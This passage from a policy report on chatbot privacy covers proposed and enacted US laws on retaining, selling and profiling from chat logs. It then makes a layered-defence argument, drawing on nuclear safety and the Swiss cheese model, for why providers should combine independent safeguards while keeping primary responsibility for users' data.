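| Longest time a provider may keep chats | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years |
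| Profiling that the bill restricts | Personality and behaviour | Emotions and vulnerabilities | Personality and behaviour |
| Risk assessment | Monthly | Results public at least quarterly | Monthly |
| Damages for a data violation | $5,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater | The same | The same |

If a two-year limit applied today, OpenAI would have to delete every covered user's ChatGPT conversations from before December 2024, and Google could no longer keep human-reviewed chats for three years. But Gemini and Copilot keep ordinary chats for only 18 months by default, so the limit would not help most of their users.

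New Jersey's A5607 might require providers to store chat logs. The bill's official statement, reproduced in *Assembly Committee Passes Chatbot User Protection Bill* (Pizarro, 2026), lists a duty to "retain in a portable and readily-usable format" a user's chat logs and make them available for download. The model bill gives users a right only to logs that the provider has kept. If the New Jersey wording means what it appears to mean, a provider that never logs chats could break the law.

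Three Assembly members introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and the Public Safety and Preparedness Committee approved it on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention. By 17 November it was waiting in the Appropriations Committee (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). To become law, it would still need approval from the full Assembly, the Senate and the governor. Pizarro reports that questions remained about its geographic scope and that one member who voted yes had reservations.

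Ross Barnes, who runs a British AI consulting firm, told Giella that a law like this would spread from one state to the rest, and that companies would apply the toughest rules everywhere to avoid maintaining 50 different chatbots. That is plausible for a rule about how a product works, but a company can easily apply a deletion deadline to only some customers. OpenAI already gives business customers different terms from Doreen's.

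Industry groups object to the liability rule more than to the storage limit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, contains a similar rule. NetChoice (2026), a trade association of technology companies, testified that the bill's core error is to classify AI systems as "products", and that Illinois already has fraud and negligence laws to deal with bad actors. Negligence law would help Doreen only if she could show what the company did wrong, and the company holds most of the evidence. NetChoice has a better case where the provider would have to pay for harm it could not have prevented at a reasonable cost.

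### Laws that have passed

The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year. Early laws in California and New York mainly required companies to tell users they were talking to AI and to respond to signs of suicide risk. Bills in 2026 increasingly add rules on data and liability, according to the forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026).

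The laws that have passed cover much less. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found four common themes: telling users that they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to people in crisis, and not posing as licensed professionals. The common themes do not include limits on storing chats. Most of the 12 laws also apply only to chatbots that act like a person and keep up a relationship with the user, although five states use broader definitions that might include a general assistant.

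Utah has gone further for mental health chatbots. Since May 2025, state law has barred companies that offer them from selling or sharing health information that identifies a user, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). It does not protect people who describe their symptoms to a chatbot outside the law's definition of a mental health chatbot.

The table sorts the main American measures by what they require of companies. The three rows marked March 2026 come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026), a survey of that year's proposals.

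| What companies have to do | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI | 12 states' companion chatbot laws | Passed: three in effect, nine to take effect in 2027 |
| Not sell or share identifiable health information | Utah, mental health chatbots only | In effect |
| Keep data secure | Florida, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania | Among the proposals in March 2026 |
| Restrict training on users' data | Tennessee, Virginia, Vermont | Among the proposals in March 2026 |
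| Limit the sharing of data | Florida, New York, Utah | Among the proposals in March 2026 |
| Delete chats after two years, and never sell them | New Jersey (A5607) | In committee |

Some proposals also include data minimisation, usually by requiring companies to collect only the data they need to provide what the user asked for. The limits legislators place on data often protect only minors, for example by forbidding companies to share children's chat logs for advertising.

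Congress had not passed a chatbot law by late August. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists three federal bills that had advanced. The House had passed the KIDS Act, and Senate committees had approved the Youth AI Privacy Act and the CHATBOT Act, the child-safety bill whose age checks Reason Foundation criticised. Any that have not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

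## Layered defences

While legislators decide, Doreen is protected only by a web page from the Ohio Attorney General, her provider's settings and her own attention. A government could improve all three at once, because warnings, filters and deletion deadlines don't interfere with one another. *Layered defences* are several independent safeguards arranged so that one can catch what another misses. How well they work depends largely on whether the safeguards are in fact independent.

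### From reactors to Swiss cheese

Layered defence began as a military tactic meant to reduce the impact of an attack as well as to prevent one, according to EBSCO's *Defense in depth (computing)*. Nuclear engineers made it systematic. The International Atomic Energy Agency report *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) describes four physical barriers that typically stand between the radioactive material in a water-cooled reactor and the public: the fuel itself, its cladding, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment. Engineers protect those barriers with five levels of measures, from cautious design to emergency plans for the surrounding area.

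The British psychologist James Reason applied the idea to human mistakes. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace his interest to the early 1970s, when he spooned cat food into his teapot. In 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes, and Reason added holes. Rob Lee later suggested slices of Swiss cheese, and Reason (2000), in *Human error*, used them to explain hospital accidents to doctors. Each slice represents a safeguard. Its holes keep opening, closing and moving, and harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

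Reason distinguishes *active failures*, the slips of people on the spot, from *latent conditions*, weaknesses that designers and managers created earlier, sometimes through sensible decisions. Doreen's upload was an active failure, while the default that keeps her letter until she deletes it is a latent condition, harmless until somebody breaks in. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming no matter how many people swat them, and latent conditions to the swamps where mosquitoes breed.

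Computer security also borrowed the term "defence in depth". The American standards agency NIST defines it as a strategy that combines people, technology and operations, according to Fraunhofer's *Defence in Depth*, a collection of official definitions.

### The layers an identifier meets

A chatbot could have about seven layers of defence. The table lists them in the order Doreen's Social Security number would reach them.

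| Layer | Who has to act | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Public bodies publish it, and users follow it | Numbers that users don't notice |
| Notice at the moment of sending | The provider or an extension's maker builds it, and the user decides | Whatever the detector misses or the user sends anyway |
| Filter on the device | The provider, the extension's maker or an employer | Whatever the detector misses |
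| Filter before logging | The provider | Whatever the detector misses, and thefts of live messages |
| Short retention | The provider, to a deadline that a legislature can set | Thefts before the deadline, and court orders to preserve data |
| Limits on training, advertising and sale | The provider and the companies it shares data with | Thefts |
| Compensation | The provider, under rules that a legislature sets | Losses that nobody can trace or price |

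Users have to act only in the first two rows, unless a filter asks their permission before it masks something. The provider has a part in nearly all the other rows.

Not all the layers in the table are independent. A notice can appear only if a detector has found something, so a number that the detector on the device misses won't trigger a notice. If the provider uses the same detector to filter data before logging, it will miss the number there too. Because OpenAI gives its filter away, several companies could end up missing the same data.

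Providers' settings can also make one layer depend on another. Anthropic, for example, stores chats for much longer if the user allows training, so one choice weakens two layers. Christakis compared five chatbots in February 2026 and found that in at least two, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down overrides the user's refusal of training for the whole conversation, and the user isn't told. He recommends separate controls for history, retention and training, and an opt-out that a feedback click can't cancel.

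### Two filters and a hundred photographs

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people are about to paste an identity number into a chatbot, and a warning stops 100 of them. The other 900 numbers go through a filter on the device, and any it misses go through a filter on the server. Each filter catches 80% of identity numbers. The device filter misses 180, and if the server filter fails independently of it, 36 of those get through.

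Now suppose that 100 of the 900 are photographs of documents, which neither filter can read, and that each filter catches 90% of the 800 typed numbers. Each still catches 720 out of 900, or 80%, so a company that tested them separately would get the same scores as before. But the device filter misses 80 typed numbers, and the server filter misses eight of those. With the 100 photographs, 108 get through, three times as many as before. Doreen's scan could easily be among them.

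The company now has money for one improvement. The table shows how many numbers would get through after each.

| Invented improvement | Filters fail independently | No existing filter reads photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 108 |
| Add a third filter of the same kind | 7 | 101 |
| Replace the server filter with one that catches 80% of typed numbers and 80% of photographs | 36 | 36 |

The replacement filter is no more accurate overall than the old one and is worse at catching typed numbers, but it helps because it catches things the device filter can't. Adding a third filter of the old kind stops only seven more numbers when none of the three can catch numbers in photographs. A reminder to cover the number before photographing a letter would stop more if it persuaded eight of the 100 people who photograph their letters.

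Tests that score each detector on its own, as Uppala's did, can't reveal this overlap. A company could measure it by running both filters on the same labelled messages and counting the identifiers that both miss.

Nuclear engineers call this a common-mode or common-cause failure. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, judges that the engineered systems at Fukushima fared remarkably well in 2011, even under conditions well beyond their design. But the plant's safety analysis relied on a rule about single failures, and the tsunami was an overwhelming common cause of failure. The IAEA recommends physical separation and diversity, or different kinds of equipment for the same job. A chatbot company could combine a pattern search with a language model from another maker, and add software that reads images.

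A company could also use safeguards that don't depend on recognising sensitive data, such as a deletion deadline, which applies to photographs as well as typed text. If the 108 numbers arrived steadily over 18 months, a 30-day deadline would leave only about six for an intruder to copy.

Multiplying failure rates works better for users' slips than for theft. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains that the metaphor directs attention to randomness rather than deliberate action. Doreen doesn't choose to upload her letter on the day the filter is broken, but a thief can keep looking until he finds a way through every layer. The protection against him is therefore probably weaker than the multiplication suggests.

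### The argument for layering

The case for layers has four premises:

1. No single safeguard catches every identifier.
2. Different safeguards miss different identifiers.
3. An extra layer costs less than the harm it prevents.
4. An extra layer doesn't weaken the others.

Therefore governments and providers should use several at once.

No single defence is fully reliable. Training cut clicks on fake phishing emails by only about an eighth, and even good detectors miss some of what they look for. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 research papers and 11 publicly available tools for protecting what people type. More than three-quarters of the papers proposed a method for every use of a language model, and over half did not discuss its limitations. All 11 tools offered protection for general chatbot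 use. Ganesh and colleagues argue that no tool can give strong guarantees, keep answers good, run efficiently, adapt to every field and remain easy to understand all at once, and that presenting one as universal will mislead people.

They want companies to build language models into particular applications, researchers to test privacy tools in particular contexts, and users to learn more about privacy. They don't conclude that everyone should use as many tools as possible, because the right set of layers depends on the situation. In one of their examples, a company gives its staff an assistant for confidential documents. Heavy safeguards make sense there because the company pays the costs and can run the protection on its own computers. In another, a non-native English speaker wants help with casual emails and cares more about speed, as long as no unnecessary identifying details go out.

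The second premise, on which the third depends, is true only if someone designs the layers to fail differently. In the earlier invented example, each identifier typed into a chatbot led to $50 of expected harm. At that rate, a third filter would prevent $1,440 of harm per 1,000 people if the filters failed independently, but only $360 if photographs got past all of them. A company that assumed independence could therefore pay four times what the third filter was worth.

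Good evidence on how several layers work together is hard to find. The chatbot experiments mostly tested a notice and the detector behind it, without a log or deadline as later layers. Britain's scam refunds combine customers' caution, firms' controls and compensation, but nobody can tell how much each part contributed. Most of the evidence on the fourth premise comes from guards at nuclear plants.

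### How one layer can weaken another

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials rushed to post more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons. Extra guards can add a way for the whole system to fail (common-mode error). Guards may slacken because they expect others to do the work (social shirking). An organisation that feels safer may take bigger risks (overcompensation).

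Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system. Common-mode errors could make the system backfire, and shirking made that worse, but overcompensation alone did not make it backfire. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, but there is also some field evidence. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn's reply to Sagan, reports some evidence from interviews with guards and other sources that side effects of this general kind were occurring at some American nuclear plants after regulators ordered tighter security. But Bunn points out that such arguments prove only that the number of guards needs careful thought. More guards might still bring a substantial benefit.

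Shirking seems plausible with chatbots because people already disagree about who should protect the data. In interviews with 21 people who used chatbots for mental health, six thought users had the main responsibility, while others named companies or governments, according to *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*. A provider could neglect its log filter because careful users have extensions, while users paste in sensitive data because they assume the provider has a filter.

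There is a little direct evidence of misplaced trust. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* reports that three of the ten students who tried the notice panel at first thought it had anonymised the details it flagged, when it had only listed them. A student who pressed "send" at that point would have disclosed those details unknowingly. Users of Rescriber also felt about equally protected by a strong detector and a weak one.

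Filters would still reduce the exposure of identifiers unless overconfidence led people to paste far more of them. In the invented example with photographs, 108 of 900 numbers (12%) get past the filters, so people would have to paste more than eight times as many before the filters did more harm than good. But a filter for identity numbers never catches a diagnosis. If trust in the filter persuades someone to mention an illness she would otherwise have kept to herself, the filter has only increased her exposure. Its notice should therefore tell users which kinds of information it doesn't check, ideally in the same line that reports what it found.

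### The user's layer as an excuse

A company can also point to somebody else's layer of defence to excuse a gap in its own. Reason criticises the "person approach" to safety, which attributes accidents to careless individuals and responds with retraining, blame and "poster campaigns that appeal to people's sense of fear". He says that separating a person's unsafe act from the institution's responsibility clearly serves managers' interests. The approach also overlooks how errors happen. Reason cites a study of aircraft maintenance that found about 90% of quality lapses were blameless, and he argues that the same circumstances tend to produce similar errors whoever is involved. The computer science students fit this pattern, since most passed on the planted numbers when nothing interrupted them.

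Some writing on chatbot security strongly emphasises the user's role. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a survey of security threats, recommends sensible layers of defence: detecting sensitive data at its source, summarising privacy policies, showing people where their data goes, and setting clear rules on retention and deletion. But it also calls education vital because users "have the most control". Users have the most control over what they type, but almost none over how long a provider keeps it or who can open the log.

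Telling people that they share responsibility for privacy may achieve little beyond giving a company something to cite later. The notice panel had a section of five frequently asked questions, and one of the answers explained how users, the technology and its providers share this responsibility. Two of the ten students opened that section, and one read part of it.

### Sharing the layers without sharing the responsibility

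Several sources divide responsibility for protecting data between users and companies. TechRadar's *5 things businesses and users should remember when using AI chatbots* says companies should delete data permanently and users should enter less of it. After an experiment with persuasive chatbots, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers replace identifiers on the user's device and warn users when a chatbot keeps asking for information the task doesn't need. They also propose interactive exercises in which users practise spotting manipulation, and oversight by researchers and policymakers. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) says users should understand the technology but holds providers responsible for users' data under laws such as the GDPR.

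Dividing the work leaves open who is responsible for a data leak when several layers fail together. Under the IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), the organisation licensed to run a nuclear plant keeps the prime responsibility for safety throughout the plant's life, and this responsibility "cannot be delegated". Designers, builders and contractors have their own duties, but those don't reduce the operator's. The agency's 1996 report adds that several levels of defence don't justify running a plant with one missing, and that emergency measures must not be used to excuse faults in the design.

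A law for chatbots could copy this in three rules:

- A provider may not count on users' caution when it argues that its own safeguards are adequate.
- A provider may not leave out a required layer, such as a deletion deadline, because the other layers work.
- A user's ordinary carelessness does not reduce what the provider owes if the data leaks from its systems.

Under the third rule, Doreen could ignore the Ohio advice, upload her letter unredacted and still have a full claim if the provider's log leaked. The advice would still be worth publishing, since following it might save her from having to make a claim. The European taskforce on ChatGPT took a similar view of data used in training.

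Providers may end up paying for harm they couldn't have prevented, because they can't stop someone from typing a number and may not know that a criminal has tricked an employee. But they can limit what any leak costs them by storing fewer numbers for less time. An exception for gross negligence, like the one in Britain's refund rule, would spare them from paying a user who published her own chat.

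The nuclear comparison also helps with apps that pass messages to another company's model. If Doreen had used such an app, the company whose name she saw would be liable to her, then recover its costs from the model company if the leak happened there. She wouldn't have to find out which of the two had leaked her number. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. A regulator can refuse to license a nuclear plant, but a company can usually launch a chatbot without permission, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on liability and fines.

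### What no filter can catch

None of the seven layers stops a model from guessing a person's age, health or money troubles from ordinary text. A limit on use can forbid a provider from selling advertising based on the guess. Short retention leaves less text to guess from, but perhaps still enough. When Llama correctly guessed a donor's country or gender, it usually needed only about 21 messages, which an active user can send in a few days.

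Christakis proposes combining the layers that don't depend on recognising identifiers. His "Sealed Mode" would be a clearly labelled option for subjects such as health, with no training on conversations, no advertising, strict limits on retention, very little human review, and encryption that prevents the company's staff from reading them. Personalisation would stay inside that mode. He argues that this should be feasible at scale, and the sealed servers that Apple and Meta already run suggest that most of it is.

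Users would still have to realise that a conversation belonged there. Someone who types "I've just been diagnosed with HIV" would probably see the point of the label, but someone who asks for low-sugar recipes would probably not think to switch it on.
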